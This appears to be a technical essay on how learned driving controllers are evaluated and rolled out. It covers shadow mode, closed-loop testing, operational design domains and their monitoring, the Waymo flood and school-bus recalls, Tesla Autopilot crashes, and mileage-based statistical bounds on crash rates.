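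Small differences mattered more in turns than on straight road. On straight road, most of the models steered back after drifting, and the four best on one simulator passed 87 to 91% of the straight stretches. Gao and colleagues took turns that three models normally passed and rotated the car by 4 degrees at the entrance to the junction. When they rotated it in the direction that each model handled worse, the models failed 3 of 17, 5 of 27 and 14 of 44 turns. Moving the car sideways by 5 cm made almost no difference. On 71 failed turns, they also rotated each plan to cancel the car's heading error, typically by less than 2 degrees. With this correction, 36 of the turns succeeded, compared with 3 when they rotated the plans by the same angle in a random direction. A disagreement of 2 degrees can therefore be harmless on a motorway but cause a failed turn at a junction, and a fleet-wide average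 would mix the two.

Gao and colleagues found that training a lane-keeping model on its own mistakes helped. The open-source model they started with passed 19% of the turns in one simulator. Training on recorded drives raised this to 51%, and DAgger in the simulator raised it to 76%. When they left out the examples from states the model had reached by itself, the pass rate fell by 9 to 15 points across three simulators.

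These comparisons all use simulators, and results differ between simulators. One model passed 68% of the turns in one of Gao and colleagues' simulators and 9% in another. Models did best in the simulator that their developers had used, passing 64% of turns there on average and 36% elsewhere. So a closed-loop score doesn't reliably show how a model will drive on a real road either, though it does expose failures that an open-loop score can't.

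### Traffic that reacts

The assumption about other road users is harder to test because testing it requires a believable model of how people respond. Evaluation methods handle this differently, and *DriveE2E* (2025) describes a hybrid of open-loop and closed-loop evaluation.

| Method | What the learned controller sees next | What other road users do |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | The result of the trusted driver's action | React to the trusted driver |
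| NAVSIM | Nothing that its own plan produced | Follow their recorded paths |
| DriveE2E | A simulated view from where it has driven | Follow their recorded paths |
| Typical closed loop | A simulated view from where it has driven | React, according to a program |

Wang and colleagues give the example of a planner that cuts in narrowly ahead of another car. In NAVSIM the other car continues along its recorded path, so the manoeuvre looks safe, but a real driver might brake hard or swerve. Excessive caution also looks better than it should, because recorded traffic never gets stuck behind a hesitant car. SafeDrive, one of their eight systems, had the highest score on all of NAVSIM's safety measures but came fifth in closed-loop driving, where the rules penalise slowness.

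Small differences in driving can also grow as a drive continues. A car that drives slightly too slowly loses perhaps 2% of its progress score over four seconds. Over a longer route, it may miss a green light, wait out the red and eventually run out of time. Wang and colleagues offer this effect as a possible explanation for the remaining gap.

A result from Gao and colleagues shows that actions that work well in the original traffic can fail badly when the traffic changes and the car cannot react. They replayed recorded human drives in one of the simulators, where the human's car could not respond to anything new. The drives scored 0.88 out of 1 in scenarios without inserted vehicles and 0.15 in scenarios with them. This test is harsher than normal traffic because some of the inserted vehicles steer deliberately towards the car.

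### Where shadow runs are good evidence

Much of this criticism applies to software that chooses actions, rather than software that only measures things. If a network estimates the distance to the car ahead, engineers can compare the estimate with a laser measurement from the same moment, whoever was steering. They can test learned vision for aircraft the same way, since other instruments can supply the true position. But the estimator's inputs still depend on who is in control. When a pilot holds the centreline, engineers get few images from three metres to the side, where the network's own errors might put the aircraft.

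Shadow runs are also good for finding rare events. If the software silently commands full braking under an empty motorway bridge, engineers can tell this is a fault without knowing what would have happened next. One such fault can refute a claim of safety that a million agreements couldn't establish. But shadow runs only cover situations that arise while the trusted driver is in control. If the software's own driving tends to lead to a particular kind of trouble, a fleet of careful human drivers may never produce an example.

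Another reply is to hand over control selectively. Gassert and Althoff (2024), in *Stepping Out of the Shadows*, trained a learned controller beside a conventional one on a simulated task in which a point must reach a goal on a flat square, usually with an obstacle. The conventional controller heads straight for the goal and gets stuck behind any obstacle in its way. In one version of the method, the software estimates the total future reward of each controller's proposed action and carries out the learned controller's action only if its estimate is higher. The combination beat the conventional controller alone, although the conventional controller still supplied more than 90% of the actions. The learned controller took over mainly behind the obstacle.

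Gassert and Althoff call this shadow mode, but the learned controller acts, so it isn't shadow mode as defined here. The method works because the software can use the results of those actions to correct its estimates. It is weakest at the start of training, when the estimates are random, and Gassert and Althoff report that the learned controller's actions got more use early in training for that reason. In their task, a point that collides just stays where it was. In a car or a chemical plant, someone would need evidence that the estimates were reliable before using them to choose which controller acts, and a log recorded in shadow mode can't provide that evidence for actions that nobody has taken.

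The most encouraging result comes from robot arms. In *Demonstration Calibrated Port-Hamiltonian Retuning for Manipulation Policies*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) chose an arm's gains, which set how stiffly it follows a learned controller's commands and how strongly it damps its own motion. They ran the controller on recorded demonstrations without moving the arm and calculated how far to scale down the standard stiffness. They call this shadow mode, though it is closer to log replay. They then repeated the calculation with data from simulated runs in which the controller did move the arm. Across three sets of tasks, the two scale factors differed by at most about 0.05. The success rate was 87.9% with gains based on the recorded demonstrations, 88.0% with gains based on the simulated runs, and 78.5% with the standard settings.

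So silent data can be a good substitute for closed-loop data, at least for choosing the stiffness. Yang and colleagues used the silent runs for this because they needed a single number that summarised many short bursts of motion, and such a summary probably changes little when the arm strays somewhat from the recorded paths. But whether the arm drops an object can depend on one bad moment, so they had to let the arm move to find out that it would succeed 87.9% of the time.

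## The operational design domain: what it specifies and how finely

A developer can make a learned controller's task easier by narrowing its operational design domain (ODD). A robotaxi that stays off motorways never has to merge at 65 mph, and its developer doesn't have to show that it can.

SAE International's *J3016* (2021), the standard that sets out the SAE levels, defines an ODD as the operating conditions under which a driving automation system is "specifically designed to function". These can include limits on weather, place and time of day, or a requirement that some road characteristic be present or absent. In one example, a vehicle drives only on a particular military base, in daylight, at up to 25 mph. Each driving automation feature has a single ODD, however many conditions it contains, and works as designed only when all of them hold.

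The developer chooses the ODD and still needs evidence that the system drives safely within it. SAE International notes that the choice can reflect business considerations such as revenue, so leaving a city out of an ODD doesn't mean the cars would drive badly there.

### Scenery, environment and moving objects

ISO (2023), the International Organization for Standardization, gives developers a common list of conditions in its standard ISO 34503. The list has three main groups:

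- Scenery covers things that stay in place, such as road types, lanes, junctions, signs and road surfaces. Traffic lights and movable bridges count as scenery.
- Environmental conditions cover weather, airborne particles, light and data connections.
- Dynamic elements cover other road users and the vehicle itself.

ISO built on a list that the British standards body BSI published in 2020. BSI's *PAS 1883:2025* is now a guide to applying the ISO standard, with more examples and added attributes for vehicle types and vulnerable road users. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, a 2026 paper on remotely operated vehicles, describes a similar "operational envelope" for ships, which also accounts for what the human operators can do.

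Under ISO 34503, a developer can include a condition, exclude it, or make it depend on another condition. A short ODD for a hypothetical robotaxi might look like this:

| Group | Included | Excluded | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Mapped city streets with speed limits up to 35 mph | Motorways, unpaved roads, railway crossings | Roadworks, if they are on the map |
| Environment | Day and night, rain up to 5 mm per hour | Snow, ice, standing water deeper than 5 cm | Above 2 mm of rain per hour, a top speed of 25 mph |
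| Dynamic elements | Cars, buses, cyclists, pedestrians | Parades and other crowds in the road | Trams, if they run on separate tracks |

ISO asks for objective boundaries. Engineers can measure whether rainfall exceeds 5 mm per hour, but they could disagree about whether it is "heavy". *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (2025) goes further by expressing ODDs in a machine-readable configuration language.

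### The claim that an ODD supports

In a safety case, the ODD supplies the "if" part of a claim:

If conditions are in D, risk is below r.

D is the set of conditions in the ODD, and r is a limit such as a number of injuries per million miles. The claim implies nothing about conditions outside D. The robotaxi above might drive well in snow or slide into the first parked car. The claim also leaves open how often the car ends up outside D. If a fraction q of its miles are outside, then:

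overall risk = (1 − q) · risk inside D + q · risk outside D

Suppose one mile in 1,000 is outside D and the risk there is 500 times r. Those miles add 0.5r to the overall risk, even if the claim about D is true.

"Risk is below r" is also ambiguous, because it could refer to the average over D or to every condition in D. Suppose the risk is 20r in rain at night and 0.5r the rest of the time. If 1% of driving is in rain at night, the average is about 0.7r, which is within the limit. In a wet winter that share might rise to 5%, and the average would then be almost 1.5r. The car would have exceeded the limit without leaving its ODD or having its software changed. A developer making a claim about average risk therefore has to specify the mix of conditions as well as D.

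### Geofences, actual conditions and training data

A geofence can enforce only the geographical part of an ODD. In one of SAE International's examples, a lorry may drive within a geofenced seaport and along a set route to a distribution centre 30 miles away, but only in daytime. At midnight, the lorry would be outside its ODD even if it were on that route. *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events* (Koopman and Fratrik, 2019) lists dozens of factors to consider when testing self-driving cars. In his summary of the paper, Koopman stresses that geofencing alone is far from enough to make the problem manageable.

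The ODD also differs from the conditions a vehicle actually meets. ISO calls the conditions around the vehicle at a given moment the "current operational domain", and the conditions where it will be deployed the "target operational domain". If a robotaxi's ODD excludes snow but its city has six snowy days a year, its target domain extends beyond its ODD. ISO acknowledges that no practical ODD will cover everything in the target domain, so it expects developers to build in fallback manoeuvres for when a vehicle leaves its ODD.

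*Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain* (2024) criticises the standards for blurring this distinction. It argues that ISO's list describes attributes of the world, and that SAE's definition doesn't relate the ODD to the world. Rainfall, for example, is an attribute of any place, while a limit of 5 mm per hour belongs to a particular system.

An ODD also differs from the training data, which contain many examples of some conditions and few of others. The hypothetical robotaxi's ODD permits rain at night, but its training data might contain only three hours of it. The data might also include snow recorded in another city, even though the ODD excludes snow. A car can therefore be inside its ODD and still encounter a situation unlike anything in its training data. Two streets can also match on every attribute in the ODD yet look very different to a neural network,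 perhaps because one has unusual shop fronts or shadows.

### A separate domain for the learned component

EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, addresses part of this problem by defining two domains in its concept paper on machine learning. The "operational domain" is the set of conditions in which the whole system is designed to work, which is close to what SAE calls an ODD. EASA reserves the term "operational design domain" for the learned component because, in its view, a description of the whole system lacks the detail engineers need to select training data and design the model.

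Suppose a vision system with a learned component helps pilots find the runway. The system's operational domain might specify airports, approach angles and visibility. The learned component's ODD would also cover properties of the camera image, such as brightness, contrast and blur caused by vibration. On a clear day, a vibrating camera could take the component outside its ODD while the aircraft was still within the system's operational domain.

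The two domains can also set different limits on the same condition. EASA allows the component's range to be narrower, for example with stricter weather limits, where the model doesn't perform well enough over the full range. Another part of the system, or the pilot, would then have to handle the remaining conditions. In exceptional cases the component's range can be wider, because this may improve the model. For instance, if the aircraft approaches at angles of 2.5 to 3.5 degrees, engineers could train the network on angles of 2 to 4 degrees so that it has examples on both sides of each limit.

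EASA uses the component's ODD to guide the collection of training and test data and to monitor the system in operation. It lists ODD monitoring separately from detecting out-of-distribution inputs (those unlike the training data), which makes sense because an input can be unusual without breaking any stated limit.

*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), from the German Aerospace Center, proposes a standard table format for writing these domains down and finds that EASA offers no further guidance on how to do so. The concept paper is not binding. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the European Union's AI Act. According to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025), this was the agency's first regulatory proposal on AI, and the public had three months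 to comment.

### Ten attributes and a million combinations

An ODD that fits in a table can still contain more combinations of conditions than anyone can test. Suppose it has ten attributes, such as rain, light and road type, each with four possible values, for a total of 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations. A fleet that drives 10 million miles would average 9.5 miles in each. Adding an eleventh attribute with four values would reduce the average to 2.4 miles.

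Real driving is far less even than this. Suppose each attribute has one common value that holds 90% of the time, the other three values share the remaining 10% equally, and the attributes vary independently. The fleet would then drive about 3.5 million of its 10 million miles in the one combination where every attribute has its common value. About 98% of the combinations have five or more uncommon values, and the fleet would drive less than a quarter of a mile in each.

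Each of these combinations is rare, but together they would account for about 16,000 of the 10 million miles. Koopman and Fratrik warn that in a large fleet, "unlikely" things happen frequently to some vehicle. They argue that developers must exclude a combination from the system's intended use, show that the system can handle it, or rigorously justify treating it as improbable.

The ODD is only one of four axes that developers have to account for. The others are the objects and events the vehicle must respond to, the manoeuvres it makes, and the faults it may have. For example, a developer might need to consider a left turn (a manoeuvre) in rain (an ODD condition) with a cyclist approaching (an object) and mud on a sensor (a fault). *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) organises part of this work by defining 21 driving behaviours and combining them with ODD conditions to produce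 families of test scenarios.

Developers may not need separate evidence for every combination, because a car that copes with rain and darkness separately may well cope with both at once. Engineers could check only pairs of values, and the ten attributes produce 720 of those. In the uneven example, the fleet would drive about 11,000 miles with even the rarest pairs, which is enough to reveal common faults but far too little to estimate a rate of serious crashes. For three uncommon values at once, the figure drops to about 370 miles. Checking pairs works only if no danger requires three or more conditions together, and Koopman and Fratrik point out that a combination can be dangerous even after engineers have dealt with each factor in it.

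Aviation researchers have tried to make the full set of combinations manageable. EASA's concept paper suggests dividing the ODD into boxes, with one dimension for each parameter, and counting the data points in each box. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, turn this into a strict measure:

coverage = relevant boxes with at least one test / all relevant boxes

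Stefani and colleagues require coverage of exactly 1. Their test case was VerticalCAS, a system that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. They divided the altitude difference into 100 ranges and the time until the aircraft are closest into 60, which gives 6,000 boxes from two of the five variables. Some of these boxes are physically irrelevant. If two aircraft are 1,500 feet apart in altitude and will pass each other in two seconds, they can't collide. Removing such cases cut the number of boxes by roughly 60%. The method also lists the boxes that still need tests.

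A 60% cut leaves 40% of the boxes, so adding one attribute with four values would more than cancel the cut. Fewer physical laws also rule out combinations on city streets. A developer could drop combinations that are merely improbable, but Stefani and colleagues note that the certification authority would have to accept this.

If the boxes are large, engineers can reach full coverage and still miss a dangerous region inside one of them. Using smaller boxes makes this less likely but requires many more tests. Because a single test is enough to cover a box, Stefani and colleagues treat coverage as a prerequisite for correct behaviour, not a guarantee of it.

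### A flooded street, a dark signal and a person under the car

When something goes wrong, it can be hard to decide whether the car has left its ODD or failed inside it. The answer affects who has to detect the problem. In a Level 3 car, the system must recognise an ODD exit and ask the human to take over, but it must handle events inside the ODD on its own. A robotaxi has no driver to ask, though its operator can watch for some exits, such as approaching snow, and call the cars back. The driving software still has to recognise events inside the ODD and respond correctly.

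Suppose a pipe bursts and covers a street with 20 cm of water. The hypothetical robotaxi's ODD excludes standing water deeper than 5 cm, so a car that drives into the water has left its ODD. The car could not learn this from a geofence or a weather forecast, because the location is permitted and the sky may be clear. If the developer had left standing water out of the table, the same flood would be a hazard inside the ODD. Koopman and Fratrik list floods among the objects a vehicle must detect, not among the ODD factors. Either way, the car has to notice the water unless someone warns it. A developer who excludes deep water therefore still has to show that the car can recognise a flood, though not that it can drive through one.

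SAE International's treatment of temporary changes complicates this case. In one of its examples, a Level 3 feature requires visible lane lines but continues through a short stretch where they are faded, using a map or the car ahead. When the lines later disappear for longer, the system prompts the human to take over. SAE explains that the first stretch isn't necessarily an ODD exit, because the system determines when a change requires a fallback. This is sensible for faded paint, but taken literally, it would mean that a car that failed to detect the flood had never left its ODD. Defining an exit by the actual conditions avoids this problem, because an exit then counts even if the car doesn't detect it.

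Whether to include traffic signals that have lost power is more of a judgement call. The sample ODD doesn't specify whether signals must work. If the developer adds that requirement, every junction with a dark signal is outside the ODD, and a power cut could force many cars to stop or turn back at once. If the developer includes dark signals, the cars must take turns with human drivers at the junction. That behaviour is harder to build and test, but it keeps the cars moving. A car can still receive remote help with conditions inside its ODD. In another SAE example, a Level 4 vehicle meets unannounced roadworks within its ODD, can't find a way around them, and receives a new path from a remote assistant.

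A car with a person trapped under it after a collision is still inside its ODD, because the street, weather and light haven't changed and the ODD includes pedestrians. The driving system therefore has to handle the situation. Excluding this case from the ODD would protect nobody, because the operator can't check for it in advance or route cars around it. The usual response to an ODD exit could also make things worse. SAE's example of a Level 4 fallback includes pulling onto the road shoulder, which would drag the person along. The developer has to show that the car can detect when someone may be underneath it and will then stay still.

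## Keeping a system inside its domain, and failures inside it

An operational design domain (ODD) reduces risk only if a person or a device keeps the system inside it. Developers can remove roads from a car's map, use sensors and weather data to detect conditions outside the ODD, or tell a human driver when not to use the system.

### Limits on a map

A robotaxi plans its route on a digital map, so its developer can rule out a motorway by removing it from the list of permitted roads. This works well for facts that rarely change, such as whether a road has junctions, and engineers can check the list before any car sets off.

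A map is less useful when the road changes, for example when roadworks close a lane. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that Waymo recalled 4,488 vehicles after some drove into closed freeway lanes, and that its temporary remedy was to stop using freeways.

### Leaving the limit to the driver

On 7 May 2016, a lorry turned left across the path of a Tesla Model S near Williston, Florida. The Tesla was on Autopilot, which steered and controlled its speed under the driver's supervision. Neither Autopilot nor the driver braked, and the Tesla's driver died in the collision. Autopilot had been on for 37 of the trip's 41 minutes, and in that time the car detected hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds.

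Tesla had told owners to use Autopilot only on limited-access highways, which traffic joins by slip roads rather than at junctions. But it had not built in any safeguard against using Autopilot on other roads, according to CFJC Today's *Investigators cite Tesla Autopilot limits in fatal crash*. The limit mattered because Tesla hadn't designed Autopilot to identify a lorry crossing the car's path, and Autopilot couldn't do so, as ETSC's *US report urges better safeguards for automated cars following Tesla crash investigation* notes.

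The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates crashes and makes recommendations but can't enforce them, blamed the crash on the lorry driver's failure to give way and the Tesla driver's inattention. It also found that Autopilot's design had let the Tesla driver stop paying attention for long periods and use the system in ways that Tesla's guidance ruled out. In 2017, in recommendation H-17-41, the NTSB asked Tesla and five other manufacturers to build in safeguards that limit such systems to the conditions they were designed for.

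Tesla replied that the driver is responsible. This argument has some merit, because a Level 2 driver must watch the road at all times and could in principle make up for whatever the software lacks. But it relies on the driver both to notice that a road is unsuitable for Autopilot and to catch Autopilot's mistakes there, and a driver who has stopped paying attention may do neither. Experience can also mislead drivers, since someone who has used Autopilot on an unsuitable road fifty times without trouble has little reason to take the warning seriously.

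In 2019 another Tesla on Autopilot drove under a lorry's trailer, this time in Delray Beach, Florida, and its driver died. The crash happened on a five-mile stretch of road with about 34 junctions and private driveways, according to Engadget's *NTSB criticizes Tesla Autopilot design in Model 3 crash report* (2020). The NTSB again blamed a lorry driver who failed to give way and a car driver who relied too much on automation. It also found that Tesla had contributed to this crash by failing to limit where drivers could use Autopilot. Tesla could in principle have used a map to enforce that limit, since junctions and driveways have fixed locations.

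Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (December 2023) covers 2,031,220 vehicles with Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that steers. Tesla acknowledged that Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse and promised a software update, which NHTSA later described as having five parts. One part gave drivers the option to switch Autopilot on with a single pull of the control. With that option on, a driver who accidentally overrides the steering also switches off the cruise control, which makes the change easier to notice. The option doesn't restrict the roads on which drivers can use Autopilot. NHTSA then opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall's remedy is adequate, and listed 20 crashes.

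H-17-41 was still open on 21 April 2026, according to NTSB's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems*. The NTSB rates the response acceptable, but the rating covers all six manufacturers together, so it doesn't show what Tesla has done. A request that NHTSA develop a way to verify that manufacturers enforce these limits is also still open. In a new recommendation, the NTSB asks the Department of Transportation for guidelines on Level 2 systems, including maximum speeds that reflect what each system can do.

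### Sensing an exit

An operator needs current information to enforce limits on driving in rain, snow or flooding. Weather services can warn of heavy rain over a city but usually can't identify which underpass has flooded. A detector on the car can find the water only when the car is close to it.

Engineers can also use an out-of-distribution test, in which software scores how much each camera image differs from the training data and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. Such a test might flag a harmless new mural and miss a flood that looks like an ordinary wet road. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), a paper on vision-based aircraft landing, points out that engineers often use machine learning because they can't fully specify the operating conditions. They therefore also lack a complete list of conditions to monitor.

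*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) sets out a safety argument for automated lorries that leave their ODD. The system must correctly measure a condition such as snowfall, recognise that the condition is outside the ODD, and carry out a manoeuvre that minimises the risk. The paper suggests tracking how often the system misses snowfall and how often the manoeuvre succeeds. If each of the three steps worked 95% of the time, independently of the others, the system would mishandle about one in seven departures from the ODD.

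On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi on a road with a 40 mph speed limit detected water that might be too deep to cross. It slowed down but kept going, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The Washington Times (2026) reports that the flood, in San Antonio, swept the car away.

On the day of the incident, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. Four days later, it decided to recall 3,791 vehicles because, on faster roads, any of them might slow for a flooded lane but not stop. The initial restrictions didn't correct that behaviour. In a letter dated 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA told Waymo to file an amended report because the company hadn't yet supplied a final remedy.

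The restriction was a sensible first step because Waymo could apply it to every car that day. But it relied on predicting where floods would occur, even though the car in San Antonio had detected the water. Until Waymo corrected the software, a car that met an unexpected flood could still have driven into it.

### When most alarms are false

Developers can catch more ODD exits by making a monitor more sensitive, but it will then usually raise more false alarms. If exits are rare, false alarms can vastly outnumber correct ones:

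share of alarms that are correct = h · e / (h · e + f)

Here h is the share of exits the monitor catches, e is the number of exits per hour, and f is the number of false alarms per hour. Suppose a robotaxi unexpectedly leaves its ODD once in 1,000 hours, and its monitor catches 90% of exits and raises one false alarm an hour. In 1,000 hours the monitor would average 0.9 correct alarms and 1,000 false ones, so about one alarm in 1,100 would be correct.

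A fleet of 3,000 such cars would produce 3,000 false alarms an hour. If a remote assistant needed one minute per alarm, handling them would fully occupy 50 of the about 70 assistants Waymo had on duty in February 2026.

Published results suggest that even one false alarm an hour would be hard to achieve. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) used 50 minutes of recorded driving to test monitors for detecting when a learned planner's intended path would lead to a collision. This task differs from detecting ODD exits but raises the same problem. With one false alarm every two minutes, a monitor called RiskMonitor-G missed 46 to 66% of the dangerous episodes. With one every 30 seconds, it still missed 16 to 29%.

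Many of the alarms in this test were correct because danger was common. The planners' paths entered a new collision episode every 26 to 45 seconds, so with a false alarm every two minutes, roughly 47 to 71% of alarms would have been correct. If the monitor performed equally well on an event that happened once every 1,000 hours, fewer than one alarm in 50,000 would be correct. The paper notes that 50 minutes of driving is too little to measure rates that matter for deployment, such as one false alarm an hour.

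*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) tests a monitor for perception errors. It assumes that a separate monitor for ODD exits already exists and filters the test data to fit the ODD, so its results don't show how well exits can be detected.

Operators can raise the share of alarms that are correct by using a monitor only when the system is more likely to leave its domain. Suppose every flood in the earlier example happens during the 1% of hours with a flood warning. In those hours a car would meet a flood once every 10 hours, and about 8% of alarms would be correct even with one false alarm an hour. Without the warnings, engineers would have to cut false alarms a hundredfold to match this. But the monitor would be off if a burst pipe flooded the road on a dry day.

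A mild response also makes false alarms less harmful, because slowing down for a moment is a small inconvenience, while stopping in a traffic lane can be dangerous. However, slowing down wasn't enough in San Antonio.

### School buses in Austin

Waymo's cars have also driven dangerously in ordinary conditions. In Austin, they repeatedly drove past school buses that were loading or unloading children, with red lights flashing and stop arms extended. Texas law requires drivers to stop for these buses.

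NHTSA opened the first federal investigation on 17 October 2025 (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025), after a similar incident in Atlanta. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) describes how a Waymo car came out of a side street, passed in front of a stopped bus near children getting off, and turned left around it.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to a software release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September. The software already included a feature that kept the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The release changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do, so it sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on.

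Waymo installed a correction in stages between 5 and 17 November and filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. It reported 12 related citations and no collisions.

The school district, Austin ISD, counted more violations. Its 20 November letter to Waymo, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), reports 19 since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week. Five came after 5 November, when Waymo assured the district that software updates were in place. In one of those five, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

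Waymo didn't finish installing the update until 17 November, so some of those five cars may not yet have had it. But FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* lists violations on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, after the installation was finished. By mid-January the district had counted 24 violations, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. In early December the district had lent Waymo seven buses and a car park for a four-hour test, but its transport director said two or three more violations followed.

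A remote assistant contributed to the violation on 12 January. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. The empty car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Its software sent a remote assistant in Michigan a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. A better uncertainty monitor wouldn't have prevented this, because the car had already stopped and requested help.

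Human drivers also pass school buses illegally, and five other vehicles passed the same bus that morning. School Transportation News reports that cameras on Austin's 519 buses record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year. Waymo's 24 are a tiny share of these, but a fair comparison requires knowing how many stopped buses its cars encountered, a figure NHTSA requested in December 2025. Human drivers seem to respond to penalties. An official quoted by FOX 7 Austin said about 98% of people cited in the first semester didn't receive a second citation. Waymo's cars share software, so a fault can recur in any of them until the company corrects it.

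The NTSB later added a violation on 25 March 2026 to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus*. In November 2026 NHTSA announced a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles, because most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA will examine the fix and the causes of the later incidents.

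The correction could have sharply reduced the rate of incidents even though most of them came after it, because the later period was much longer. The faulty release had been in wide use for about two months when Waymo finished correcting it, and almost a year passed between then and the recall query. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that NHTSA is keeping the total confidential, so outsiders can't calculate the rate. It also quotes Waymo as saying that the company has received no citations since March.

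### Why an ODD limit does little against ordinary hazards

The 12 January violation happened in daylight and clear weather, on a dry street with a 35 mph speed limit. Waymo could have declared stopped school buses outside its ODD, but the car would still have had to recognise them, as with deep water. The safe response would still have been to stop and wait, which the law already requires.

A limit on operating hours would be easier to enforce because it needs only a clock. In its November letter, Austin ISD asked Waymo to stop its cars from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that they would obey the law. This would have avoided most school runs, though not midday trips, but it would have closed the service for more than eight hours a day, including both rush hours. Waymo refused, and Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025)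 reports that the company believed its recent software fixes were enough. More violations followed, which suggests that this was too optimistic.

Waymo restricted its cars within a day of the San Antonio flood. The difference between the flood and school bus cases probably comes largely from how much service a restriction would remove. Floods are rare and weather services can often warn of them, so avoiding them means giving up few trips. School buses run every school day through the neighbourhoods that a robotaxi service wants to cover, so the developer has to make the car respond to them correctly or give up much of the service. The NTSB has asked NHTSA to evaluate how well developers' safety plans cover school buses, and it rates NHTSA's response as unacceptable.

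## Staged rollout: what safe operation at one stage says about the next

A staged rollout relies on the argument that a controller that has worked so far can be trusted with more cars, hours or streets. This argument has five premises, and any one of them can be false even if the others are true.

| Premise | What would break it |
|---|---|
| Later driving resembles earlier driving | A move from dry suburbs to a snowy city centre |
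| The harms that matter would have shown up by now | Too few miles for a fatal crash, or a log that leaves out important details |
| The software stays the same | An update, including one that fixes a known fault |
| The cars stay within the limits of the stage | A car that drives into a flooded street or a closed lane |
| Expansion depends on the evidence | A launch date that the company will keep whatever happens |

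A software update introduced the fault behind Waymo's school bus violations in Austin, so the miles its cars had driven before the update provided no evidence about it.

### How much a clean record rules out

Suppose a fleet drives n miles without a fatal crash. If the true rate were r crashes per mile, the chance of such a clean record would be about e^(−r·n). This falls to 5% when r·n is about 3, which gives a simple rule:

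95% upper bound on the rate ≈ 3 / n

After a million miles without a failure, engineers can rule out failure rates above three per million miles with 95% confidence. A rate of one per million is still plausible, because it would produce no failures over that distance 37% of the time.

The classic benchmark comes from *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND. Given the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a developer would need 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. At the same pace, 3,000 cars, the size of Waymo's fleet in February 2026, would take about five months. But those cars would already be deployed, so their driving can't justify the deployment in advance.

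The test is also hard to pass. A controller exactly as safe as the average American driver would have only a 5% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death, and one ten times safer would still fail about a quarter of the time. Kalra and Paddock estimate that a developer who accepts that deaths will occur, and wants to estimate their rate to within 20%, would need 8.8 billion miles, enough to observe about 96 deaths.

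Injury and crash rates can be tested in fewer miles than death rates because injuries and crashes are more common. Americans report 77 injuries and 190 crashes per 100 million miles, so the 3/n rule requires about 3.9 million injury-free miles or 1.6 million crash-free miles. An operator can use these results to judge the risk of death only by assuming that the learned controller's ratio of minor to fatal crashes is similar to that of human drivers, who have about 70 reported injuries for every death. A controller that has few minor collisions but occasionally fails to detect a pedestrian at high speed could have a very different ratio.

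Some faults are so rare that a small pilot fleet is unlikely to find them. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite data from large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error about once in 5,000 years of operation. Ten test cars running continuously would encounter a given fault of this kind about once in 500 years, while 3,000 cars would encounter it about every 20 months.

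### The chance that the next stage stays clean

An operator deciding whether to expand needs a prediction as well as a bound. The simplest one starts from a uniform prior, which treats every possible rate as equally believable before the cars have driven at all. The clean record then makes high rates less believable, in proportion to e^(−r·n). Averaging the chance of a clean next stage over all the rates gives:

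chance of no event in the next m miles = ∫ e^(−r·(n+m)) dr / ∫ e^(−r·n) dr = n / (n + m)

A stage as long as all earlier driving therefore has a 50% chance of including the first event. For a 95% chance of no event, the stage can be at most one nineteenth as long as the driving so far, or about 53,000 miles after a million event-free miles.

Splitting an expansion into many small steps doesn't change the total risk. If each step has a 95% chance of passing without an event, fourteen steps roughly double the distance driven, and the chance that all of them pass without an event is about one half, the same as for a single step of that total size. Small steps help because the operator can stop after the first event, before many more cars are on the road.

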